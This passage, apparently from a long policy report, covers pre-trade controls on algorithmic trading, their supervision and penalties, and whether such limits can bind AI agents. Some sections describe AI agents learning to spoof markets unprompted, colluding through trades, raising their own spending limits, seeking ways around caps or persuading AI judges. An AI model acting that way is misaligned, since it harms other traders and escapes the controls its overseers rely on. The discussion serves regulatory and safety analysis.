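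The FCA's judgment of "adequate" needs some caution because it rests on documents, data and meetings. The FCA describes no test in which anyone sent a bad order to see whether the controls stopped it. Knight's own reviewers had also concluded that their firm complied. Ten firms is a small sample. If one trading firm in ten had inadequate controls, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and nothing suggests that the FCA chose its ten at random.

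The FCA's previous review, in February 2018, found that some firms had no suitable process for identifying which of their trading was algorithmic, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA flags algorithmic trading concerns*. A firm can't set limits for an algorithm it doesn't know it has. By 2025 most of the ten firms kept a complete inventory of their algorithms, and the self-assessments had improved. But some firms still kept poor records of how they developed and tested algorithms, and still gave too little thought during testing to whether an algorithm might manipulate the market. The comparison is rough because the 2018 findings also covered investment banks and investment managers.

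ESMA launched its EU-wide exercise with national regulators in January 2024 (ESMA, 2024). They had been looking at pre-trade controls since the flash crash of May 2022 and had already sent questionnaires to a sample of firms. *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls* (2024), from the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow, lists what they examined, including how firms chose their limits, how they used hard and soft blocks, who oversaw the controls, and what happened when a firm outsourced its trading to a country outside the EU.

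Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* reported in July 2025 that most firms had the controls but did not always manage them well. The announcement gave no figure for "most", which could mean 55 percent of firms or 95 percent, a big difference for a control meant to stop rare disasters.

In the United States, FINRA examines brokers and publishes a list of the faults it finds. Several have stayed on the list for years:

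| Fault | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required limits are missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The broker can't justify the level of a limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procedures for raising limits and restoring them are weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The broker doesn't understand or control a vendor's tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some types of order skip the price checks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody adds up a customer's activity across separate systems | No | Yes | Yes |
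| The broker has no proper record of its yearly review | No | Yes | Yes |

In 2022, FINRA described brokers that let a trading venue set the limits on their bond orders. Some of these brokers weren't sure what the limits were and couldn't monitor their usage against them during the day. In its list for 2025, FINRA noted that some brokers left certain orders out of their price checks, and gave closing auction orders as an example. A year later, it added other "aggressively priced" orders to the example. This exemption is worrying because aggressively priced orders are the most likely to trade at a bad price.

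FINRA's lists don't show how many brokers had each fault, so a fault that comes up every year may be rare or widespread. A longer list may only mean that examiners are looking harder. Still, the first four faults were on the list 11 years after the rule took effect, and again in 2026. Two of them closely resemble failures that had been public since 2014. Morgan Stanley raised a limit on request, and Wedbush lacked exclusive control of its customers' settings.

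The newest findings come from the FCA, which published observations on wholesale banks, which serve companies and other financial firms, on 2 November 2026. Algorithmic trading controls were among the topics. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) draws on supervisory work, risks that have become real problems, and the banks' internal auditors. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reported that failures had led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions.

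That sounds much worse than the clean result for the ten trading firms a year earlier. Banks may be worse at this because their systems can be more complex. Citigroup's orders passed through several systems that relied on one another for checks, while a small trading firm can run one system from end to end. But the FCA also used different evidence, and a collection of problems that have already happened will always look worse than a review of a mixed group of firms.

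### What happened to trading when unfiltered access ended

Supervisors' reviews describe the controls but don't measure their effects. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) measures the US rule's effect on the cost of trading. It compares US trading before and after 30 November 2011, the deadline for brokers to start checking orders against credit and capital limits.

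The study is based on the idea that delaying one trader can help another. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a stock at $50.00, and news arrives that makes it worth $50.03. A fast trader buys at $50.00 before the market maker can change the offer, and the market maker loses three cents a share. Market makers cover such losses by charging everybody a little more. If a risk check slows the fast trader by a fraction of a millisecond, the market maker may change the offer in time.

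The *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”* describes a sample of 120 US stocks, 40 each from large, medium and small companies, from October 2011 to January 2012. There was one observation per stock per day, 9,600 in all. The main regressions adjusted for each stock's price, volatility and turnover, and for any steady trend over the four months.

Fast trading did slow down. The share of trades that hit a new best offer between 100 and 200 microseconds after it appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points. Market makers also got quicker relative to everyone else. After a trade on another exchange, the share of revised or cancelled offers on Nasdaq that came within three milliseconds rose by about 1.1 percentage points. There was also less activity overall. The coefficient for the logarithm of the number of quotes was −0.280, which means a fall of about 24 percent:

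$$e^{-0.280} - 1 \approx -0.24$$

The same conversion gives a fall of about 15 percent in the number of trades.

Trading became slightly cheaper. The study measured cost by the effective spread, the distance between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best offers to buy and sell. The spread averaged 0.067 percent, or $6.70 on a $10,000 trade, and fell by about 40 cents, or 6 percent. Market makers' losses to faster traders fell by roughly the same amount, and what they kept after those losses didn't change. Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that competition had led market makers to pass the whole saving on to the people who traded with them.

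The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013), a blog post by the brokerage Themis Trading, quotes a paper by four academics that was probably an early version of the study. That paper reported a 9.6 percent fall in effective spreads.

A simple before-and-after comparison could reflect something else that happened that winter, such as the usual year-end lull. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore repeated the test around 30 November 2012, when no rule changed, and found no significant effect. They also compared 80 of the US stocks with 80 Canadian stocks of similar size that didn't trade in the United States. Quotes and trades fell in the US group relative to the Canadian one, and so did trading costs.

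They found no improvement around July 2011, when most of the rule took effect, including the checks for mistaken orders. The gain seems to have come from the exposure checks that followed in November.

The study has some weaknesses. The rule applied to every US stock at once, so none could serve as a control, and the Canadian data were cruder. At least one large broker, Knight, also hadn't complied on time, so the study measured the effect of a rule that not every broker was following.

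More importantly, the study measured the cost of trading, not the number of errors. Its results would have been much the same if every broker had set its new limits too high to stop anything, because a useless check delays an order as much as a good one. The study does weaken the critics' argument that compulsory checks would make trading slower and more expensive, since the average trade became cheaper even though trading got slower.

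### Did firms leave to escape the checks?

Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that the delay had forced some traders who depended on speed out of the market. Such firms had expected trouble. In November 2011, Markets Media quoted Adam Afshar, head of the automated trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, who feared a two-tier market in which brokers traded faster than their customers.

A customer with this worry could register as a broker and connect directly to the exchange. It would still have to run the checks, but on its own equipment, whose speed it would control. The fall in quotes doesn't show how many firms did this, how many left the market, or how many stayed as they were and sent fewer messages.

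The Canadian data contain a small hint that some activity moved there from the US. In the comparison stocks, which averaged about 18,900 quotes a day, daily quotes rose by about 3,400 after the deadline, while the number of trades hardly changed. Fast traders who found the US less attractive might have caused the increase, but so might many other things. If some of them did move, the Canadian comparison exaggerates the fall in US quotes.

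Escaping the Market Access Rule would have been difficult for most firms. It covers every order sent to a US exchange, wherever the sender is, so a firm could avoid it only by trading something else. Switching to a US broker with looser limits would have been much easier, but Chakrabarty and colleagues' results can't show whether firms did this, because they are for whole stocks rather than individual brokers.

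### Penalties and losses

The rules also work, if they do, by making firms afraid of the consequences. The main cases give an idea of how large the penalties were and how long they took to arrive:

| Case | Trading loss | Penalty | Penalty as a share of the loss | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | $460 million | $12 million | 3% | 14 months |
| Morgan Stanley, 2012 | $5.3 million, at its customer Rochdale | $4 million | 75% | About 2 years |
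| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | $38 million | $7 million | 18% | Almost 2 years |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $48 million | £62 million, or about $78 million | 160% | 2 years |

Citigroup's penalty is the only one that exceeded the loss, and it also covered years of other problems with the firm's controls. Morgan Stanley's penalty looks high relative to the loss only because the loss was small. Someone else bore that loss, so the penalty may have been most of what the error cost Morgan Stanley.

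On one view, the size of the penalty hardly matters, because a firm that can be destroyed by 45 minutes of trading losses already has an excellent reason to install a limit. Knight's shareholders gave up most of the company within a week, and it is hard to believe that another $12 million would have made any trading firm more careful.

Two later cases count against this view. Rochdale's Apple trade went through Morgan Stanley less than three months after Knight's failure, and Goldman's error came a year after Knight's. Both banks had seen what a trading error could do, and both were still lifting limits without good reason. They prove little about the average firm, since others may well have learned from Knight without making the news, but they do show that fear of loss didn't make every firm careful.

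The other view is that a firm considers only its own losses, although its errors also hurt others. Suppose a control costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious fault from 2 percent to 1 percent. A fault would cost the firm $60 million and other traders another $60 million. The control saves the firm $600,000 a year on average, so the firm won't buy it. When other traders' losses are included, the control saves $1.2 million a year and is worth having. The firm would buy it only if the expected penalty for a fault were at least $40 million. A penalty as large relative to the firm's loss as Knight's was would be about $1.6 million, which adds only $16,000 a year to the value of the control.

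The $60 million of harm to others is an invented figure, and the real one is hard to estimate. A firm's loss can overstate the total damage, since much of Knight's loss was a gain for whoever traded against it. It can also understate the damage. When the exchanges cancelled the worst of Merrill Lynch's Anadarko trades, they spared the seller most of the cost but took away trades that other people had made in good faith. Every such rescue, including Goldman's, weakens the argument that losses themselves deter firms, so Schapiro had a point when she refused to bend the rules for Knight.

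Small firms have another reason to take too much risk, because they keep the profit if a gamble works but can't lose more than they have. The broker's limit on the customer's exposure restricts that risk directly, whether or not the customer fears the consequences.

The case for penalties seems strong, but they would do more good if regulators imposed them without waiting for a large loss, as the SEC did with Wedbush. A firm that has never had an accident can imagine such a penalty more easily than a loss like Knight's. Penalizing firms this early requires regulators to find missing controls through inspections and be willing to act on what they find.

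The FCA's follow-up to its 2025 review was gentler. The FCA disclosed in a reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had asked two firms for attestations, which are formal commitments to make improvements. It had made no further data requests since the review, though only about a month had passed. The mild response was probably reasonable, since all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls.

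### The errors that nobody sees

None of these reviews or studies contains a count of erroneous trades before and after the rules. The *Regulatory Report Card* (2014), from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, described the Market Access Rule as based on a "presumption" that erroneous trades may have dramatic effects on prices. The effect of Knight's router on prices makes that presumption easy to defend, but it is much harder to say how many errors the rule has prevented.

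Successful blocks rarely become public. The FCA did report how much of Citigroup's basket the hard blocks stopped, but only because the rest got through. If they had stopped the whole basket, the trader would have retyped the order and hardly anyone outside the bank would have heard about the mistake.

This makes it hard to tell whether a firm has effective controls or has just been lucky enough to make few mistakes. Suppose one firm makes 1,000 serious mistakes in ten years and blocks 990 of them, while another makes ten and blocks none. Each sends ten bad orders to the market, so they look the same from outside, but the second would be far more dangerous if it traded as much as the first.

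Even a sharp fall in visible errors after 2011 would be hard to attribute to brokers' checks, because exchanges were adding safeguards in the same period. US exchanges began pausing trading in individual stocks in 2010, after the flash crash, and began introducing price bands in 2013. In Europe, the 2018 reforms put new duties on trading firms and exchanges at the same time. The exchanges' measures could explain any drop in wild price swings.

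None of the later firms in the main cases lost nearly as much as Knight. Better limits may partly explain this, and they certainly helped at Citigroup. But with so few cases, luck could account for much of the difference.

Most firms that trade by algorithm probably have pre-trade controls now, and many of them probably manage those controls badly. The ESMA and FINRA findings are similar, but supervisors choose which firms to examine and tend to pick those where they expect trouble. How often the controls stop a serious mistake is unknown.

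Regulators could find out. ESMA already expects firms to count how often their limits trip, and exchanges know how often brokers ask them to cancel erroneous trades. With both sets of records, a regulator could calculate:

$$\text{share of mistakes stopped} = \frac{\text{mistakes blocked}}{\text{mistakes blocked} + \text{mistakes that reached the market}}$$

Separating real mistakes from legitimate orders that tripped a limit would take work. Firms might also be reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that fines them. A regulator could partly address this by publishing only industry-wide totals.

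## Do these rules already bind AI agents that trade?

The Market Access Rule and RTS 6 already cover many of the orders that AI agents place, although neither mentions AI. The US rule applies to any order a broker sends to an exchange, whatever produced it. In Europe, software that sets an order's price, timing or quantity counts as an algorithm, even if it is a language model. It is less clear who must test an agent that somebody else built, or what happens when an agent manipulates the market with orders that pass every check.

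### An order from a customer's agent

*Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that retail brokers began connecting AI agents to their platforms in early 2026. A customer links a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to a brokerage account, and the model can then place orders. ThinkMarkets, IG Group, eToro and Robinhood offer this. Robinhood launched its agent accounts in July, and at least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million active users showed interest within a month.

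Robinhood told Adoni that customers can limit the money and assets an agent can access, watch what it does, and disconnect it at any time. "When appropriate", the agent shows the customer an order before placing it.

Suppose a customer puts $2,000 into an agent's account and asks it to buy $200 of a company's shares. The agent misreads the amount and orders $2,000 worth. The order could meet these checks:

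| Check | Who controls it? | Would it stop the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the agent's money | The customer, using the broker's tools | No, the account holds $2,000 |
| Preview of the order | The customer | Only if the agent shows a preview and the customer notices the mistake |
| Price, size and credit checks under the Market Access Rule | The broker with market access | No, the order is small and its price is normal |
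| Price bands | The exchange | No, for the same reason |

The limit on the agent's money still stops it from spending more than $2,000. It works much like a parent order, provided the agent can't borrow, sell short or trade products that can lose more than they cost.

The third check may not apply. US retail brokers often send customers' orders to wholesale trading firms, which can fill them from their own holdings. Orders filled this way never reach an exchange, so the Market Access Rule doesn't require anyone to check them. The broker and the wholesaler still have good reason to reject obvious mistakes, but this mistake isn't obvious.

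A cap on the agent's money protects less well against slow losses. Adoni describes recent contests in which leading models traded with real money. Most of the models lost money and traded too much. If buying and reselling costs 0.1 percent of the account each time, an agent that does it 20 times a day loses about 2 percent a day, or a third of the account in 20 trading days. A daily limit on turnover would help, but brokers may not want to add one. Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, points out that a broker charging for each transaction may gain from an agent that trades around the clock.

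### Who answers for the agent?

Robinhood says customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and behave. Sophie Gerber, who runs the regulatory reporting company TRAction, took a similar view, telling Adoni that a person who gives an agent permission to trade is as responsible as if they had placed the orders themselves.

That may settle who pays for the $1,800 of unwanted shares. But a contract with a customer can't release a broker from its own legal duties. If a broker with market access lets an agent's order reach an exchange when the order exceeds the customer's credit limit, the broker has broken the Market Access Rule.

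Responsibility for testing the agent is harder to assign. A retail customer isn't an investment firm, so they have no duties under RTS 6. ESMA holds firms responsible when they execute orders from someone else's algorithm. That might cover a broker executing orders from a customer's agent, but ESMA may not have had retail customers in mind. The rules on direct electronic access probably don't apply, because EU law reserves that term for clients who can choose the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market, and few customers of a trading app can do that.

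The EU's AI Act adds little for now. ESMA notes that the Act doesn't class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list of such uses comes up for review every year. An AI system that interacts directly with people may have to disclose that it is an AI.

The British regulator has addressed customers' agents more directly. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy. Firms should also prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. Firms need a way to recognize an agent, find out what its owner has allowed it to do, and help the customer if something goes wrong. A week later, the FCA described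 good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

In the United States, FINRA told brokers in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns about agents that act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended. It suggests that brokers track what agents do and restrict what agents can do. These suggestions concern brokers' own use of agents, so they don't settle what a broker owes a customer who trades through the customer's own agent.

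When an agent's trade leads to a dispute, the first problem may be finding out what happened. Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer, told Adoni that a defensible system would keep the customer's original instruction, the data the agent received, and every warning and block, and would show which version of the agent acted. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. In the example, such a record would quickly show that the customer had asked for $200 of shares.

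### How much trading do regulated firms leave to agents?

Regulated firms seem more cautious than some retail customers. The best evidence is a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published in October as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents.

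Of those 105 firms, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, mostly to help people make decisions. About 46 percent had agents that could act within preset rules, which is close to a bounded agent. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9 percent used agents to execute trades or planned to do so within a year.

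JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

These answers are self-reported and understate how much AI affects trading. *AI in Trading* (2026), a paper by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, says that firms mostly use AI inside larger trading systems. For example, a model may forecast prices and trading volume for a conventional algorithm, which then splits up the order and sends it. Few people would call that model an agent, but ESMA counts machine learning that influences an order's parameters as part of algorithmic trading, even if it doesn't execute anything.

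The survey also raises doubts about how well firms understand the AI systems they use. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网. A European trading firm that relied mainly on a supplier's assurances about a trading algorithm would have trouble meeting its duty under RTS 6 to understand the algorithms it buys.

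### Orders that pass every check and still break the law

Pre-trade checks have no information about why anyone sent an order, and some orders are illegal only because of the reason behind them.

In spoofing, a trader places an order to create a false impression of supply or demand and cancels it before it trades. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares and the highest bid is $50.00. The trader enters an order to buy 20,000 shares at $49.99, hoping it won't trade. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids to $50.03. The trader sells the 1,000 shares at the higher price and cancels the large order. That order was worth about $1 million and priced close to the market, so it would pass a 25,000-share cap, a 5 percent price collar and a $5 million exposure limit.

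An AI agent might learn to do this without being told to. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn a reward. FMSB describes an agent rewarded for executing trades well. The agent could learn that placing large orders on the other side of the market and quickly cancelling them affects the chance that its real orders trade. The paper doesn't cite a real case of this.

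US law would have difficulty with an AI agent that discovered spoofing by itself. In futures markets, the Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors can often infer a human trader's intent from messages or past behavior. With such an agent, perhaps nobody at the firm intended to cancel anything, and it is unclear whether the agent's pattern of behavior could count as intent. The firm might still be liable for poor supervision, and anyone who saw the pattern and let it continue would find it harder to claim innocence.

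European law is easier to apply to AI agents because the main prohibition in the Market Abuse Regulation doesn't mention intent. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price.

The US could drop the intent requirement too, but intent helps distinguish spoofing from honest market making. Honest market makers cancel most of their orders as prices move, so a large cancelled order is weak evidence of spoofing. It would be more practical to make firms watch for suspicious patterns across many orders, as RTS 6 already does. FMSB also wants independent controls that look for prohibited patterns. Aristidou told Adoni that "The AI did it" is no defense for a firm with inadequate surveillance.

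Surveillance gets harder when several agents are involved. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School study that simulated AI programs trading with one another. The programs could manipulate prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to each other's trades. FMSB argues that the risk of collusion between agents is in principle no different from the risk with two human traders. That may be true of the harm, but human traders who collude often leave messages that investigators can find, while the programs in the simulation would leave only their orders.

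### When does a retrained model need a new test?

Retraining a model on new data can change its behavior without a code edit that others could review. ESMA therefore includes retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting an algorithm. ESMA also warns that small changes can add up unnoticed, and frequent retraining makes this more likely.

Whether a firm catches this drift depends on which earlier version it compares the model with. Suppose a firm retrains a model every night and retests it only if its average order size has changed by more than 10 percent. If the size grows by 1 percent a night and the firm compares each version with the previous one, it will never retest the model, even though the size doubles in 70 nights.

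If the firm instead compares each version with the last one it tested, the tenth night's version will trigger a new test, because 1.01¹⁰ is about 1.105. The firm would also need to track other features, such as how often the model cancels orders, since a model can start spoofing without changing its average order size.

Some models change too quickly to test. FMSB gives an example of two firms whose agents make markets in corporate bonds and keep learning from their own trades. Each trade can change the agent slightly, so the version that passed the test is soon out of date. A firm could let the agent learn only between tests, but the agent would then adapt more slowly to the market. FMSB acknowledges that this much autonomy would make it hard to decide how to test a system and whether its controls are "reasonably designed".

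A further problem for retail customers' agents is that an AI company may update the underlying model without the customer or the broker noticing. Neither has a clear duty to test the new version, and testing might not be very informative anyway. FMSB says a model should, at a minimum, give the same output under the same conditions, but in the contests Adoni describes, the models made very different decisions when given the same instructions.

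### Are limits on orders enough?

FMSB thinks existing controls give firms a sound basis for managing AI and sees no clear need for separate rules at present. It expects attempts to explain models' decisions to reach practical limits as models become more complex, so it would rather judge models by their outputs. A firm may not know why a model forecast a certain price, but it can check later whether the forecast was right. Size limits and price collars also sit outside the model, so they cap the damage it can do however it reaches its decisions.

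This argument is strong when it comes to a firm's own losses. A connected exposure limit would have stopped Knight's router before anyone understood what was wrong with it, and would stop a neural network in the same way. But an exposure limit doesn't satisfy everything regulators ask for. ESMA says trading algorithms should be explainable and firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. If FMSB is right about the limits of explanation, some firms will have to use simpler models or give explanations that don't mean much.

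The argument also depends on the model being unable to change its own limits. FMSB says the risks would change if firms built AI into the control layer or let it trade without human supervision. At a retail broker, an agent that can log in with its customer's password and change the account's settings may be able to raise its own spending limit. The SEC objected to a similar weakness at Wedbush, where customers could change the limits on their own trading.

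In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said it was unrealistic to expect people to review or approve automated actions at the speed of agentic trading, Adoni reports. She said officials were considering safeguards such as kill switches and circuit breakers. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants had already told the Bank this kind of human oversight was breaking down. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA, has put more emphasis on having the right level of human oversight, according to Carolan.

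Both views can be right, because agents trade at very different speeds. A saver can easily approve each purchase by an agent that buys shares once a month. But if an agent sends ten orders a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, every minute of trading requires five minutes of review. Even when there is time to review every order, approval only helps if the person pays attention, and Citigroup's trader clicked past 711 warnings.

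The safeguards Breeden mentioned are familiar, but agents may need them in a new place. Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms that connect to AI agents allow Claude. Suppose 5,000 customers of different brokers each give an agent $2,000, and the same news leads all the agents to buy the same small company's shares. Together they would spend $10 million on a stock that might normally trade $5 million a day. Every order would be within its customer's limit, and no broker would see the orders sent through the others.

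The Bank of England has a similar concern about the whole financial system. It warned that if many agents respond to similar information, they could amplify swings in prices, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. FMSB also lists herding as a risk, but considers the danger limited for now because trading firms' AI isn't very autonomous. It published its paper in February, when retail brokers were only starting to connect agents.

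Limits on individual orders can't do much about herding, just as they couldn't in the flash crash of 2010. An exchange could slow the rise in the small company's shares with price bands or a trading halt, but it couldn't easily tell which orders came from the same model. The company that runs the model could stop it at every broker at once. The Market Access Rule places no duty on that company, and RTS 6 does so only if the company is also an investment firm. However, Albu reports that the FCA has warned technology providers that they may need its authorization if their agents carry out regulated activities.

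## Could the same model bind AI agents outside trading?

A company can cap the e-mails an AI agent sends or the money it spends, much as a broker caps a customer's orders. These caps work best when harm grows with the number of actions. They do little to prevent harm from a single action that looks ordinary. Unlike Knight's router, an agent pursuing a goal may also look for a way around them.

### Who wants to borrow from trading?

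The security specialist Phil Venables compared high-speed trading with AI agents in his 2026 article *High Frequency Trading and Lessons for Agentic AI*. According to *Agent Infrastructure* (2026), o16g's digest for people who build agents, the article likens the controls on high-speed trading to fixed rules and automated risk management for AI. The digest advises engineers to copy the real-time limits, kill switches and audit trails used in trading.

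A blogger writing as ssavitt goes further in *The Blueprint Already Exists*, calling the match between the two accountability problems "exact" and proposing AI equivalents for four parts of financial regulation. One is the clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and guarantees both sides of a trade. Its equivalent would be a gate that blocks an agent's action unless a valid authorization is on record. A broker's pre-trade check would be a closer match for that gate, because a clearing house handles trades after they happen. The post also partly promotes a company that would build such gates, so its claim of an "exact" match deserves some skepticism.

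In *Useful Is Not Governable*, another blogger, meelod, draws the more modest lesson from Knight that companies should separate what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may do with approval, and what it may never do. Otherwise, agents gradually gain powers as someone adds a plugin, connects a database, and finally automates the last manual step.

The most detailed design comes from Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a controlled market where many agents trade services with one another. If transactions suddenly multiplied, circuit breakers would first slow the fastest agents and could eventually pause all non-essential activity. A tiny tax on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding one another with requests.

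Tomašev and colleagues also worry that safety checks will make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. One of their suggestions is safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. The SEC faced the same problem with brokers and made the checks compulsory. The history of unfiltered access is a reason to prefer the SEC's approach, since the fastest customers wanted fewer checks rather than better ones.

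Other papers use the 2010 flash crash as a warning. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that a similar crash among AI agents could spill over into the real economy. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that AI agents could probably exploit instability, or even cause it on purpose, in more flexible ways than trading algorithms can. As in 2010, though, limits on each program would do little to prevent such a crash.

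Outside finance, there may be nobody who can pause a market. In IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025), Peter Atanasoff, a marketing executive and former consultant, worries about agents in less regulated markets and imagines a retailer's agent with a rule to order 12 months of stock from China. The retailer could cap its own agent's purchases, but if hundreds of retailers' agents placed such orders in the same hour, there would be no exchange to pause them.

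*From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses trading firms as a case study in layered controls, from circuit breakers that act within milliseconds to daily risk reviews and quarterly rule changes. But one layer doesn't make up for the lack of another. Knight had slow controls, including a yearly review and nine signatures, but no fast control on its router.

### What the critics say

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the rules for algorithmic trading an inadequate foundation for autonomous systems, partly because they refer to "persons" or "firms" making decisions. This objection is weak against the Market Access Rule, which applies to an order no matter what produced it.

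*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) argues that trading controls assume a system behaves consistently between reviews, but a model that keeps retraining doesn't behave consistently. A limit restricts what the system may do but doesn't show whether how it makes decisions has drifted.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 complaints a day and may refund up to $100 for each. At first it grants 20 percent of the requests, at an average of $50, which costs $10,000 a day. After some months of retraining it grants 60 percent at the same average, which costs $30,000 a day, even though no refund has exceeded the limit. A daily cap on refunds would contain the cost, but somebody would still have to find out why the agent was granting more requests.

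Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, likewise reject one-time testing for systems that learn. They would add continuous monitoring inside firms, monitoring agents run by regulators, and independent auditors. These critics want to add to the limits rather than replace them. The design in *The Agentic Regulator* still has room for simple rule-based blocks, and Aldridge and Krawciw call automated rule checks necessary but not sufficient.

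People also disagree about who should have the legal duty. Azzutti, who teaches financial technology law at the University of Glasgow, compares MiFID II's duties on firms that use trading algorithms with the EU AI Act's duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. He thinks the AI Act's approach may be better. The provider knows more about a model's training and weaknesses, but the company using the model is better placed to choose a limit because it knows more about its own customers and normal workload.

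A single list of limits seems unlikely to work for every agent. *AI Governance after MiFID II* (2026) argues that MiFID II, which regulates by type of activity, already struggles with the variety of AI within finance. Agents in hospitals, law firms and warehouses vary even more.

### Does an agent's work have the features that make trading easy to limit?

Every order to a US stock exchange has to go through a broker. No checkpoint like this covers everything AI agents do, but some of their actions pass through one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives the example of payments, where transaction limits and fraud checks apply to people and agents alike. It adds that an agent cannot argue its way past these controls, even if someone has tricked it into attempting a bad payment.

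A company can build a checkpoint for its own agent by removing its direct access to other systems and sending every request through a gateway. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes several layers of containment. The innermost is a sandbox, a closed-off space where the agent's programs run. Around it are restrictions on files and networks, then limits on requests and spending. Tighter containment makes the agent less capable, but it can make more autonomy acceptable. The coding tool Codex CLI can offer a "full-auto" mode because its sandbox limits the damage the agent can do.

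A broker can apply one limit to very different orders because it can add them up in dollars. E-mails, deleted records and altered medical notes have no common unit, so a company needs a separate limit for each kind of action an agent can take, and has to think of every kind.

Even money can be a misleading unit. Suppose an agent sells someone the right to buy shares from it at $50, without owning any. It might collect $200, but its potential loss is unlimited because the share price can keep rising. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems for trading options with AI agents. In ten of them, an agent could risk an unlimited loss with either no gate or one it could clear itself.

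**Checks that need no judgment.** A machine can tell that 501 is more than 500. It can't decide as simply whether an e-mail is misleading or whether a medical summary leaves out an important symptom. Agents can have mechanical checks for part of their work, but not for all of it. Wang and Saxena list hard limits that suit other fields, and it is easy to imagine a mistake that each would miss:

| Field | Limit outside the model | What could still pass |
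|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Dose limits in ordering systems and infusion pumps | A normal dose of the wrong drug |
| Law | A citation check before filing | A real case that doesn't support the argument |
| Software | Narrow permissions and usage quotas | A harmful change to a file the agent may edit |
| Payments | Transaction limits and fraud scoring | A small payment to the wrong supplier |

Tomašev and colleagues accept that fixed rules can't assess complex work, and they propose using AI judges instead. They add that the judges would need independent providers, strict testing and protection against manipulation. An AI judge might catch many errors that a fixed limit misses, but an agent can try to persuade it because it reads text and evaluates arguments.

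Mathematical proof doesn't remove the need for judgment either. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes using Lean, a program that checks proofs, to guarantee that a financial agent's actions obey the rules. That could make the check extremely reliable, but a proof that an order is below $1 million doesn't show that $1 million was a sensible limit or that the client wanted the order.

A US broker needs a license and can lose its own capital if a customer's trading program malfunctions. Most companies need no license to deploy an AI agent. Unmitigated Risk's *AI Agent Security* contrasts Knight, whose liability was never in doubt, with AI agents, where responsibility might fall on the user, the developer or the deploying company. Legislators could settle this by naming a gatekeeper, as the SEC did with brokers.

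Outside trading, it would be harder to put enough of the gatekeeper's money at risk. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the victim or an insurance pool. This could work for a late delivery or a botched purchase. But a $50,000 bond would do little for 80,000 people whose medical records an agent had published, and it is hard to say what bond would be adequate.

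**Full records.** Records are the easiest feature to copy, since software can log every action an agent takes. ssavitt proposes recording the time, the instructions in force, the action, and a code computed from the agent's inputs, which would reveal any later change to them. ssavitt also wants investigators to be able to replay a decision, which is harder because a language model may give a different answer the second time, or its developer may have replaced it by then.

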